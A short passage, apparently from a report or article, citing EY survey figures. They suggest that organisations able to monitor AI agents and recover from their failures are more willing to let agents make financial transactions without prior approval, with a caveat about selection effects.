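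Monitoring could also reduce interruptions if it lets a company drop some approvals. EY found that organisations able to monitor most of their agents, detect problems and recover from them were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54%, compared with 33% of other organisations). But only 6% of the sample, about 105 organisations, had all these controls, and they may have trusted agents more to begin with.
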